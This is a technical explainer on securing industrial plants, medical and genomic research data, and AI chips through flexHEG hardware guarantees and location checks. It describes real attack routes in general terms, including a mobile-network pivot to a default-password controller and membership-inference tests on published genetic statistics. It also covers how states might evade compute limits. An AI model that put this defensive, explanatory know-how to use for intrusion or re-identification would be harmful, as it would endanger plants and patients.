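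Maintenance was under way that morning, so the plant assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. The refinery's engineers had similarly misjudged an attack in June 2017. Both attacks looked like ordinary faults, which cause most stoppages. CERT Polska therefore wants plants to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* points out that EU law requires much less.

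The attackers reached the heat plant from a wind farm that had no direct connection to it. Both sites communicated with the grid operator over a private mobile network that let any device on it contact any other. The industry generally regards such networks as closed to outsiders. The attackers moved from the wind farm's firewall to its mobile router, and from there to a controller at the plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to enter an industrial network in this way, and says the same configuration is common in Poland and probably elsewhere.

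The plant's staff restored the turbine's controllers by resetting them to factory settings and loading backups, which shortened the outage but deleted the controllers' logs. This was surely the right decision in midwinter, and other plants would do the same. The attackers then destroyed the controller they had come through and reset the router and firewall at the wind farm.

Investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened. They relied partly on the mobile network operator's logs, which the attackers had not erased, and partly on luck, because the router's old software preserved its event records through a reset. To recover the erased logs, the investigators needed a copy stored elsewhere, which a hash chain would not have provided. CERT Polska now recommends that plants collect logs centrally.

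### Zones and conduits

The main international standards for industrial security, IEC 62443, deal with such routes by dividing a plant into zones. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, such as all the safety controllers. A conduit is a connection between zones. *New TRITON ICS Malware Is Bold and Important*, advice from the security vendor Nozomi Networks after the refinery attack, describes conduits as controlling the flow of data between zones. The owner lists every conduit, decides what may pass through it, and blocks everything else. An intruder in the office network then has to get through several controlled points to reach a safety controller.

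The method depends on a complete list. Polish grid operators protected one conduit by requiring all communication with a wind farm's RTU to use a simple serial protocol, which makes it harder for someone who takes over a substation to attack the operator's own network. But nobody had set requirements for the mobile router's administration page. At the farm where the attack on the heat plant began, a second cable connected the router to the farm's network, and the attackers used that cable instead of the serial link. CERT Polska advises plants to treat a private mobile network that they cannot inspect as no safer than the internet.

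Firewalls usually control the conduits, but their rules are software settings, so an attacker with administrator access can change them. In the 2025 attack on Polish energy sites, the attackers had this access at every farm.

### Data diodes

A data diode is a connection that physically carries data in only one direction. In the usual design, a light source on the plant's side sends data down an optical fibre to a sensor on the office side. The office side has no light source and the plant's side has no sensor, so no data can come back. An attacker who takes over every computer in the office still cannot send a command to the plant through the diode. No password or setting changes that, and the protection does not depend on someone remembering to turn a key, as it does with the Triconex controller.

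A diode makes ordinary communication awkward, because most network protocols expect the receiver to acknowledge what it gets. Plants put a computer at each end to work round this. The one inside the plant accepts the data and supplies the acknowledgements, and the one outside passes the data on to its destination. But the inside computer never learns whether anything went missing on the fibre. A common remedy is to send everything more than once. Suppose one message in 10,000 gets lost at random and the plant sends a million messages a day:

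```
sent once     1,000,000 × 1/10,000        =  100 missing a day
sent twice    1,000,000 × (1/10,000)²     =  0.01 missing a day
```

The second figure is about one message every hundred days. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example while the receiving computer restarts, so both copies of a message can be lost together. Numbering the messages lets the receiver detect a gap, but it cannot request the missing messages.

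An outward diode makes updates and remote control harder. Staff have to carry software in by hand, and Jeffries and colleagues note that the Stuxnet worm got into isolated networks on removable drives. A second diode pointing inwards can deliver updates, but attackers could also send data in through it. Nobody can control the plant from outside through an outward diode, so it would not suit an unstaffed wind farm that the grid operator has to be able to switch off remotely.

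Nuclear plants are much better suited to diodes because they have staff on site at all times and rarely change their safety systems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71, first published in 2010, describes a layout that sorts a plant's digital systems into levels, with safety and security systems at the top. Data may flow only outwards from the two highest levels, and a system at a lower level may not start a connection to a higher one. A diode is one way to enforce this. The guide describes an acceptable method but is not binding, so plants can propose alternatives.

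At the Saudi refinery, a diode between the safety controllers and the rest of the network would have blocked the intruders' route if the engineers' safety workstation was on the protected side. Engineers would then have had to go to that workstation to make changes. Dragos describes the same drawback for a firewall that lets outsiders only read data, and considers it tolerable because safety programs should change much less often than ordinary ones. A diode could also have sent copies of the Polish plant's logs to an outside store, where they would have been hard for the attackers to erase.

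### Guidance on AI in operational technology

AI gives companies a new reason to open connections into their plants. They might use it to predict when a pump will fail or to suggest better settings for a furnace, and the model may run in a distant data centre. In December 2025, a few weeks before the Polish attack, CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries published guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

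The guidance favors designs where the plant sends out the data the AI needs, directly or through an intermediary, without giving the AI lasting access to the plant's network. This can be done in software, so it is weaker than a data diode, but the two work well together. A model that predicts pump failures needs only readings from the plant, and its warnings can go to an engineer's screen outside, but a model that adjusts a furnace every few seconds has to send commands in. The owner could run such a model inside the plant to avoid the permanent connection, but someone would still have to bring in new versions and check their signatures.

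The agencies say that people remain responsible for safety and that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant. They want a person involved in important decisions, and they want AI systems to fail without disrupting operations, so that the plant can keep running on conventional controls or by hand. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

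A person can overrule a bad decision only if the instruments show that something is wrong. At the refinery, the operators' screens looked normal throughout the shutdown, and prosecutors allege that the attackers wanted the screens to look normal during an accident. Someone supervising an AI system through the same network would have the same problem. Jeffries and colleagues therefore recommend protection that does not depend on programmable equipment, such as pressure relief valves and safety circuits built from relays.

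## Medical and genomic research: secure analysis and time-stamped protocols

A hospital cannot let outsiders read its patients' data, whereas an industrial plant can usually tolerate this as long as nobody interferes with its controls. Medical researchers must keep patients' records confidential but also let other scientists check how they reached their results. These needs conflict because the most direct way to check is to look at the records.

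### Sending the analysis to the records

OpenSAFELY is a platform for analysing the records that general practitioners (GPs) keep on patients in England. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford develops it and NHS England, which runs the health service, controls the data. Earlier attempts to copy GP records into a central database and pass them on caused such disquiet that 3 million people opted out, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). OpenSAFELY leaves the records with TPP and Optum, the two companies that already store them for GP surgeries, and takes the analysis to the data:

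1. A researcher applies to NHS England, which decides whether to approve the project.
2. The researcher writes the analysis code and tests it on dummy data, random records with the same structure as the real ones.
3. The researcher submits the code, and the platform runs it inside the data centre.
4. The researcher looks at the resulting tables and graphs in a secure viewer called Airlock, and asks to release some of them.
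5. Two trained checkers examine each file and approve it, ask for changes or reject it.

The dummy data helps reconcile the two needs. Researchers write their code without seeing a real record, so the code can't contain anything about a patient, and they can publish all of it. Anyone can then check the analysis for mistakes or reuse it.

Many other research services remove names and addresses and let researchers work directly with the remaining data, known as pseudonymised data. OpenSAFELY treats such data as still identifiable, because someone could find a celebrity's whole record by searching for details already in the news. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026) cites the best-known case, in which a researcher identified the health records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by matching them with the voter register.

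Each time code runs on real patient records, OpenSAFELY enters the job in a public log, with the name of the person who requested it. Researchers must publish the code when they publish their results or within 12 months of first running it on patients' data, whichever comes first. Until then, the public may know that a job ran but be unable to read its code. Git, which stores the code, links its versions in a hash chain, but the job log is a website run by OpenSAFELY's own team, and readers rely on that team to list every job.

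By February 2025, OpenSAFELY was supporting 181 projects from 30 organisations, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025). OpenSAFELY's *Secure analytics platform for NHS electronic health records* reports that the platform covers over 58 million people. That figure includes Optum's patients, whose records were closed to researchers in January 2026 pending a funding agreement between Optum and NHS England.

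Most of the protection comes from rules and people, with no special hardware. The output checkers must pass an exam, and they finish most requests within a week. Some of the platform's developers and lead researchers, who hold contracts with NHS England, can access the pseudonymised tables when building the tools requires it. A TEE would add little protection against TPP or Optum, because both companies already hold the records lawfully and need to read them to serve GPs. It is more useful where the data would otherwise go to someone with no right to see it, which happens often in genetics.

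### Phasing a genome inside an enclave

People inherit two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. A common genetic test reports which two letters a person has at each position, but not which copy each letter is on. Someone with A and G at one position and C and T at another could have either of these pairs:

```
A ... C  and  G ... T        or        A ... T  and  G ... C
```

Phasing means working out which of a person's genetic variants lie on the same copy of a chromosome. Software does this by comparing the person's data with a large reference panel of other people's sequences. Most researchers lack such a panel, so they upload their volunteers' genomes to a server that has one, and the server's operator can read them.

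In *Secure phasing of private genomes in a trusted execution environment with TX-Phase*, Dokmai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) moved genome phasing into an Intel SGX enclave. The user's computer checks the enclave's attestation, sends the genome over an encrypted channel and gets the phased version back. They tested TX-Phase at 19,959 variants on chromosome 20 in 424 people from the UK Biobank, whose correct phasing was known from their parents' or children's data. The largest reference panel had 400,000 sequences.

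| | TX-Phase, in the enclave | SHAPEIT4, unprotected | Eagle2, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 20, one person | 123 seconds | 93 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Whole genome, estimated | 82 minutes | 63 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Accuracy | No significant difference from SHAPEIT4 | No significant difference from TX-Phase | Lower than TX-Phase, except with the smallest panel |

Most existing phasing servers use Eagle2, so switching to TX-Phase would more than double the computing time but slightly improve the results. The enclave accounts for only part of the added time, since the same program took 19% longer inside it than outside.

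The rest of the work went into preventing side channels. Like the tokenizer in TDXRay, ordinary phasing software reads different parts of memory depending on its input, in this case a person's genome. TX-Phase reads memory in a pattern that does not depend on the genome, which would normally require scanning the whole panel repeatedly. But many people share identical stretches of DNA, so the program stores each distinct stretch once and scans the shorter list. This made one search step more than 35 times faster.

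Arithmetic can also leak information through timing, because processors take longer to handle some fractions than others. TX-Phase avoids this by using whole numbers with a scale attached. It changes the scale for a whole group of numbers at once, so it can store the probabilities 0.00012 and 0.00034 as 12 and 34 hundred-thousandths. A fixed scale of one thousandth would round both to zero.

These measures conceal which data the program uses and how long it takes, but not repeated ciphertexts on the memory bus, which TEE.fail exploited. Volunteers' privacy therefore still depends on whoever houses the server.

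### Pooling data from several hospitals

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests huge numbers of genetic variants for links to a disease or trait. Most links are weak, and a single hospital rarely has enough patients to find them. Hospitals can pool their data in an enclave without showing it to each other.

In early versions of SGX, the enclave's memory was too small to hold the full variant data. *Sketching algorithms for genomic data analysis and querying in a secure enclave* (2020) describes SkSES, which works around this limit by storing compact summaries of the variants instead. It ran about a hundred times faster than the best cryptographic methods of the time. The summaries evidently made the results somewhat less accurate, because *Learning-augmented sketching offers improved performance for privacy preserving and secure GWAS* describes a later version that set aside memory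 for the variants most likely to matter and was up to 40% more accurate on benchmark data.

Intel's server processors have since added support for much larger enclaves. Rosenblum's *SECRET-GWAS* describes a system that spreads the work over more than a thousand SGX processor cores in Microsoft's cloud. The system analysed population-scale data from ten independent sources in 4.5 minutes with linear regression, and in 29 minutes with logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no traits such as having a disease.

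*NitroGene* (Ali and Harmanci, 2026) was designed for convenience. It runs standard genetics software unchanged in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and each hospital checks the attestation itself before uploading anything. A pooled GWAS of a million variants took about as long as the unprotected version (the two times were 44 and 54 seconds). However, Amazon's hypervisor both isolates the enclave and signs the attestation, so hospitals have to trust Amazon in a way that SGX is meant to avoid. The main demonstration used four groups of people from a public dataset in place of hospitals. This shows that the software works, but provides little evidence about whether hospital lawyers would accept it.

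Encrypted computation has gone further with real hospitals. Two methods do most of the work. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In multi-party computation, each participant splits its numbers into random-looking shares and gives them to different computers. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many of their patients carry a variant, without revealing their own counts:

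```
                   computer 1   computer 2   computer 3
hospital A:  12        55           81           76
hospital B:   7        30           48           29
hospital C:  20        91           64           65
total                  76           93           70      (mod 100)

76 + 93 + 70 = 239, which leaves 39 = 12 + 7 + 20        (mod 100)
```

Hospital A picks 55 and 81 at random, then chooses 76 so that the three shares add up to its count, 12, modulo 100. Each computer receives only random numbers, and even two of them pooling their shares cannot work out A's count. Adding is easy, but the computers have to exchange messages to multiply, and a GWAS needs an enormous number of multiplications.

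*Secure and Federated Genome-Wide Association Studies for Biobank-Scale Datasets* (Cho, Froelicher and colleagues, 2023) combines the two methods in a system called SF-GWAS. Each hospital does as much of the computation as it can on its own unencrypted data and shares only encrypted intermediate results, which nobody can decrypt unless all the hospitals cooperate. On a dataset of 22,683 people, the analysis took 4.6 hours, compared with 64.3 hours for an earlier method that sent the whole encrypted dataset back and forth.

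The researchers also tested SF-GWAS on data from 31,293 patients at seven American centres, though they ran all seven parts on their own virtual machines. SF-GWAS found 73 places in the genome linked to body mass index, 71 of which earlier research had already reported. When they analysed each centre's data separately, they found two such places in one centre's data and none in the other six. The SF-GWAS results closely matched those from an ordinary analysis of the combined, unencrypted data.

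| System | Whom the hospitals must trust | Test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECRET-GWAS | Intel, and whoever houses the servers | Population-scale data from ten sources | 4.5 or 29 minutes |
| NitroGene | Amazon | A million variants | Under a minute |
| SF-GWAS | No chip maker or cloud company, since decryption needs every hospital | 31,293 people, 38 million variants, seven centres | 17.5 hours |
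| SF-GWAS | The same | 275,812 people, 93 million variants, six regions | 5.3 days |

The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but TEEs are clearly much faster. Speed may not matter much for this kind of research. Researchers who have waited a year for ethical approval and data agreements can wait another five days for results, whereas a chatbot user will not wait even a minute. The stronger advantage of TEEs is flexibility, because hospitals can run existing software in them, while specialists have to redesign each analysis for encryption.

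EPFL, which helped develop SF-GWAS, reports in *A new cryptography framework for secure genomic studies* (2025) that all five Swiss university hospitals have installed it. In the Netherlands, researchers have used multi-party computation to follow patients who had weight-loss surgery at one hospital and a second operation at another. Privacy law had prevented them from linking the two records by exchanging identity numbers. According to *Hospital Transfer Between Primary and Secondary Metabolic Bariatric Surgery in The Netherlands*, each hospital's data was split among several servers belonging to a trusted third party. The method is most secure when different organisations run the servers, since one organisation holding all the pieces could in principle combine them.

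### What published results can reveal

Neither a TEE nor encryption protects the results that researchers publish. Suppose a study reports that 31 of 412 patients with a rare illness needed intensive care, and a second table, limited to patients under 90, reports 30 of 411. Subtracting the second table from the first shows that the only patient aged 90 or over needed intensive care, which neither table reveals alone. A neighbour may know who that patient is. OpenSAFELY's checkers look for such disclosures, but they can compare a new table only with earlier ones they know about. Pooled hospital data carries a similar risk, because if only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own figures from the total to get the other's.

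Genetic results are harder to check by eye. A GWAS may publish how common each variant was among its patients. Someone who already has a person's genome can use these figures to test whether that person took part, which reveals that they have the disease. Let g be the person's own frequency for a variant (0, ½ or 1, depending on how many copies they have), p its frequency in the general population and m its frequency in the study. The test adds up, over all the variants,

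```
T = sum of (g − p) · (m − p)
```

For someone outside the study, T should be near zero. A participant's data moves each m very slightly towards their own g, so their T tends to be positive. The effect on any one variant is far too small to notice, but it adds up across variants. With n people in the study and L independent variants, a participant's T is on average about √(L/n) standard deviations above an outsider's. For 100 patients and 10,000 variants this is 10, which leaves practically no doubt that the person took part. For 10,000 patients it is only 1, which is weak evidence. Participation is therefore easiest to detect in small studies of rare diseases, whose patients are already the easiest to identify.

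AI models trained on patients' records are also a kind of published result. Ay and colleagues describe attacks that use a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of records, and researchers have reconstructed medical images from those updates. The conditions in such experiments often favour the attacker, and Ay and colleagues note that there has been no confirmed mass re-identification of people in large research collections.

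The most rigorous defence, differential privacy, adds enough random noise to each result before release that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of e^ε. For a simple count, this takes noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11 and the published count is typically wrong by about 10, which hardly matters for a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 8 useless. Simmons and Berger (2016), in *Realizing privacy preserving genome-wide association studies*, found that every earlier way of picking out the most significant variants with differential privacy had been either too inaccurate or too slow, and proposed a faster and more accurate one. No method can avoid the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, which is worst for small groups of patients.

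### Time-stamping a trial protocol

The other need, keeping research open to checking, arises before there are any results. A trial's protocol names its primary outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked. If a heart drug fails to reduce deaths, the researchers may be tempted to report that it shortened hospital stays and present this as the question they had been asking all along. A time-stamp makes the substitution detectable:

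1. Before the trial starts, the researchers save the protocol as a file and compute its hash.
2. They publish the hash somewhere they cannot later change it, such as a newspaper or a blockchain.
3. When they report the results, they release the protocol file as well.
4. A reader hashes the file, compares the result with the published hash, and then compares the outcome in the protocol with the one in the report.

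With made-up hashes, the reader might find:

```
hash published before the trial                         6e 13 a8 f0 ...
file with "Primary outcome: death within 28 days"       6e 13 a8 f0 ...    matches
file with "Primary outcome: days spent in hospital"     c9 52 07 3d ...    does not match
```

In 2016 Greg Irving and John Holden used Bitcoin to time-stamp the protocol of a trial whose authors had reportedly switched outcomes, following a method that Benjamin Carlisle had described on a blog two years earlier. They converted the protocol to plain text, hashed it, used the hash as the private key of a new Bitcoin account and sent a small payment to that account. Anyone with the same text can recreate the key, find the account and read the payment's date from the blockchain. The procedure costs very little and does not depend on a journal or a registry staying in business. However, the text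 must match exactly, because even one extra space leads to a different account.

A more serious weakness is that readers can't tell from a hash how many protocols the researchers stamped. Suppose they stamp 20, each with a different primary outcome, and later release only the one that fits their results. If the drug does nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes the usual 5% test of significance is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The released protocol would still have a valid time-stamp. A public trial registry, where researchers describe each trial in readable form before it begins, makes this much harder because people can see duplicate entries. The best use of a time-stamp is probably to protect the registry's history from later changes.

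Time-stamps also do not force researchers to publish. *Improving data transparency in clinical trials using blockchain smart contracts*, another proposal from 2016, cites a study suggesting that more than half of trials had failed to report their methods and results as US rules require. The weak point is that few readers compare registered outcomes with published ones, though they already can.

*Blockchain technology for improving clinical research quality* recommends time-stamping every step of a trial, not just the protocol, so that researchers can prove that data existed without disclosing it. The hash of a short record can still reveal its contents. If a file records only whether patient 17 lived or died, anyone can hash both possibilities and see which one matches, so the researchers have to add a long random number to the file before hashing it. In *Prototype of running clinical trials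 in an untrustworthy environment using blockchain*, Wong, Bhattacharya and Butte (2019) ran the raw data of a completed trial through a system of this kind and tested whether the system withstood tampering.

### Surgisphere and data that nobody could check

A blockchain can help against someone who alters clinical trial results after recording them, but not against someone who invents them. Some supporters expect more than this. *Blockchain Technology in Healthcare*, a 2019 review, suggests that a blockchain can help eliminate falsified data from clinical trials.

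In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 Covid-19 patients, which found more deaths among those who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had collected records from 671 hospitals on six continents. Within days the World Health Organization suspended part of a large trial of the drug. Journalists then noticed that the study reported more deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded by then. Surgisphere said a hospital had been assigned to the wrong continent. The other authors commissioned an independent review, but Surgisphere refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, citing its agreements with the hospitals. On 4 June those authors retracted the study, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another that used the company's data.

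If Surgisphere had hashed each record on the day it arrived and published the hashes on a blockchain, the records would still have matched their hashes, whether or not the patients existed. Running the analysis in a TEE would not have helped either, because the program would have processed whatever data Surgisphere supplied.

A comparison with an independent source, the official count of deaths, exposed the problem. Monitors in ordinary drug trials make a similar check when they visit hospitals and compare the trial's data with patients' original notes. OpenSAFELY has part of this protection built in, because GPs write the records to treat patients and the researchers who analyse them can't add to or change them. The records can still contain doctors' mistakes. A second team with NHS England's approval can also run the published code on the same records, a check that nobody outside Surgisphere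 could make on its data.

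## Hardware guarantees about how AI chips are used: the flexHEG proposal

If two governments agreed to limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, each would want proof that the other was complying. But an inspector who can read a rival's training code can also copy it. A neutral inspector might solve this, although *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) says it would be extremely difficult to find one that every major power trusts.

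The British research agency ARIA commissioned a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). A flexHEG would add a small second processor, called the guarantee processor, to each AI chip and seal the two in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The guarantee processor would observe what the chip does and sign statements about it. These statements could cover the amount of computation used to produce a model, the chip's approximate location or a model's score on a safety test.

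### The processor, the enclosure and the rules

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so it can read the data and instructions going in and out, and it encrypts what leaves. The design should be open source, so that rival states can examine it and compare it with randomly chosen finished chips. As a further precaution against a back door, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests using three processors from different manufacturers that run the same program and vote, much like the modules in a Triconex safety controller.

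The enclosure stops the owner from disconnecting the guarantee processor. One design embeds a fine wire mesh in the walls and constantly measures its electrical resistance, which changes if a drill breaks the mesh. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine is unplugged. When the enclosure detects a break, it erases the secret keys so the device can no longer sign anything. It could also destroy the chip, for example by discharging large capacitors into it.

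How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the guarantee covers past or future work. For a claim about past work, inspectors only need to be able to tell later that someone opened the enclosure. A promise about future work requires an enclosure that disables the chip when opened, because otherwise a state could openly break the seals and continue training.

Manufacturers already sell small security modules with tamper-responding enclosures. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices had the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140, all from IBM or Private Machines. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or coolant that removes the heat has to pass through the enclosure without leaving an opening for a probe.

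The guarantee processor runs the rules as firmware and accepts a new version only if enough of the named parties have signed it. To stop owners from ignoring an update, the processor could block the chip unless it receives a fresh licence, say every three months. A data diode pointing inwards could deliver licences to an isolated data centre without letting any data out.

### Proving that a training run stayed under 10^26 operations

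Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA H100, and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work:

```
10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40           =  4 × 10^18 operations a second
90 days × 86,400 seconds        =  7.776 × 10^6 seconds
4 × 10^18 × 7.776 × 10^6        =  3.1 × 10^25 operations
```

This is less than a third of the limit. Even at 100% use the chips would reach only 7.8 × 10^25, so anyone who knew that these chips did all the computation could accept the claim without counting operations. Showing that nothing else contributed is harder, because a developer could split one large run into several that look unrelated, or train on other chips and bring in the result.

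Petrie and Aarne's method therefore counts every operation that could have influenced the model:

1. Each chip restarts with its memory empty. Its guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The guarantee processor counts the chip's operations, using the chip's own performance counters, the instructions sent to it or its power use.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its log. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own log and keeps the higher figure for entries it already has.
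4. The guarantee processors also log a hash of any data that comes from outside the cluster.
5. When the finished model leaves, a guarantee processor adds up the log and signs a statement that the total was below 10^26. It does not have to reveal the exact figure.
6. The verifier checks the signature against a list of genuine devices' public keys, and checks which version of the rules the device was running.

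The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice. With tiny numbers:

```
                                   log afterwards
chip A does 2,000 operations       A: 2,000
A sends its result to chip B       A: 2,000
B does 1,000 operations            A: 2,000    B: 1,000
B sends its result back to A       A: 2,000    B: 1,000     total 3,000
```

If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the 3,000 that B reported to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for 10,000 chips is only 280 kilobytes.

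Step 4 deals with a developer who stops just below the limit, exports the partly trained model and loads it again as "data" for a new run. The rules could require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or require proof that its hash is at least three months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with this delay, reaching 10^27 operations in runs of 10^26 would take at least 30 months. The delay would slow this kind of evasion considerably, but a developer willing to wait could still do it.

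The count also has to be accurate. If the AI chip's own counters are not trustworthy, the guarantee processor can repeat a random sample of the declared calculations and compare the results, which won't match if the developer declared a small calculation but ran a large one. If the processor repeats one calculation in 1,000 and the developer falsifies 10,000, the chance of missing all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Describing and checking real training runs in this much detail is still a research problem, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a way to do it would take about 24 person-years.

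### From firmware to new chips

There are four ways to add such functions to AI chips, and the quicker ones give weaker protection.

| Option | Petrie and Aarne's estimate | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE on existing servers | Near term | Needs no new hardware | Records what ran, but cannot stop the owner from running something else |
| New firmware on existing chips | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Can block a chip that has no current licence | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and a physical attack may bypass the signature check |
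| An added or replaced part, such as the network card | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Can work with different makers' chips | Easier to separate from the chip, so it depends heavily on the enclosure |
| A guarantee processor built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Hardest to tamper with, and has the best view of the work | Needs the chip maker's help and cannot be added to existing chips |

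The last estimate allows 1 to 4 years from when a manufacturer begins work to change the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced models. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. Even if a manufacturer had started when their report came out in April 2025, new chips could not have met that date, and would have replaced older ones for the most advanced models at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

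They consider the network card the most promising part for an outside team to modify, because data passing between servers has to go through it and data centres can already swap one maker's card for another's. They propose a project costing $10 million to $100 million, beginning with an enclosure that only shows tampering. The card would not see traffic between GPUs in the same rack. This matters little for a limit of 10^26 operations, since a rack of 72 chips at the speed assumed above would do only about 2.2 × 10^23 in 90 days.

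As of late 2026, no one appears to have built a complete flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends working on simpler measures in parallel, such as licences that chips can check offline. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use in fine detail, one of the measurements a guarantee processor would need.

The closest working technology to a flexHEG is the attestation in current GPUs and processors. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have been developing ways to use it to sign a record of the code and data in a training run. An auditor needs detailed logs to use such a record, so this approach reveals more than a flexHEG would. It also relies on keys like the one the TEE.fail researchers extracted from an Intel server. Petrie and Aarne think it may be good enough for regulation within one country,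 where a company would struggle to hide a serious attack on its own hardware, but not between rival states.

### Checking where a chip is

Checking a chip's location is a much simpler guarantee, and the United States may soon require it. US export rules bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the US Department of Justice in describing a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

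In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most

```
8 × 300 / 2  =  1,200 kilometres away
```

which rules out anywhere in mainland China. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Real networks add delays of their own, so the method gives only a rough location. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, expects it to identify the country.

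The method has two weak points. Someone who extracts the chip's key can have a computer in Singapore respond to the location check in place of a chip in Beijing. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, and the check then shows that a chip is missing but not where it went. A flexHEG could go further by preventing the chip from running until it has proved its location.

Dorsey (2026) says in a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, that developers have demonstrated timing checks on H100 chips. Google's parent company, Alphabet, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to two sources cited in the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

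### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's position

Eight US House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to provide a way to verify the chips' location. One of its sponsors, Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, had also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, Reuters reported earlier that year. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a milder draft that excludes consumer hardware, avoids mandatory kill switches and postpones more invasive measures until after a feasibility study.

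*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, lists three methods the draft bill would accept: inspections of data centres, statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Only the last resembles a hardware guarantee. If regulators accept the other two, the law could take effect without any change to the chips.

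Congress returned to the bill in late 2026, after a national-security scandal involving NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested that Congress could put such measures into the annual defence bill, which he thought the president would not veto. The negotiated text of the defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act. Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As of 9 December, the bill still had to go through the House rules committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk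 försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, NVIDIA mainly worries that foreign customers will suspect a back door and buy elsewhere. Transformer argues that timing a chip's responses does not require a back door. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says NVIDIA has called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop". The Fund also objects that the trade associations demand validation at global scale before any mandate while opposing the deployment that would provide it. Foster says NVIDIA's engineers told him privately that they could do what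 the bill would require, although they never put this in writing.

NVIDIA has since moved some way towards tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) notes that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators on 3 December that NVIDIA had deployed it to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang said at the same hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will make tracking mandatory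 for certain foreign customers, which matters more because smugglers will not volunteer to run a monitoring tool.

### Attacks by states that own the chips

A flexHEG has to resist tampering by its own owner, which may be a government with excellent laboratories and as much time as it needs. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per chip is not publicly known.

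Under the flexHEG proposal, a state that wanted to cheat secretly would have to open many enclosures without inspectors noticing. If it had tampered with 500 of 10,000 chips, and inspectors who can recognise the damage examined 60 at random, the chance that they would miss every altered chip is 0.95^60, or about 5%.

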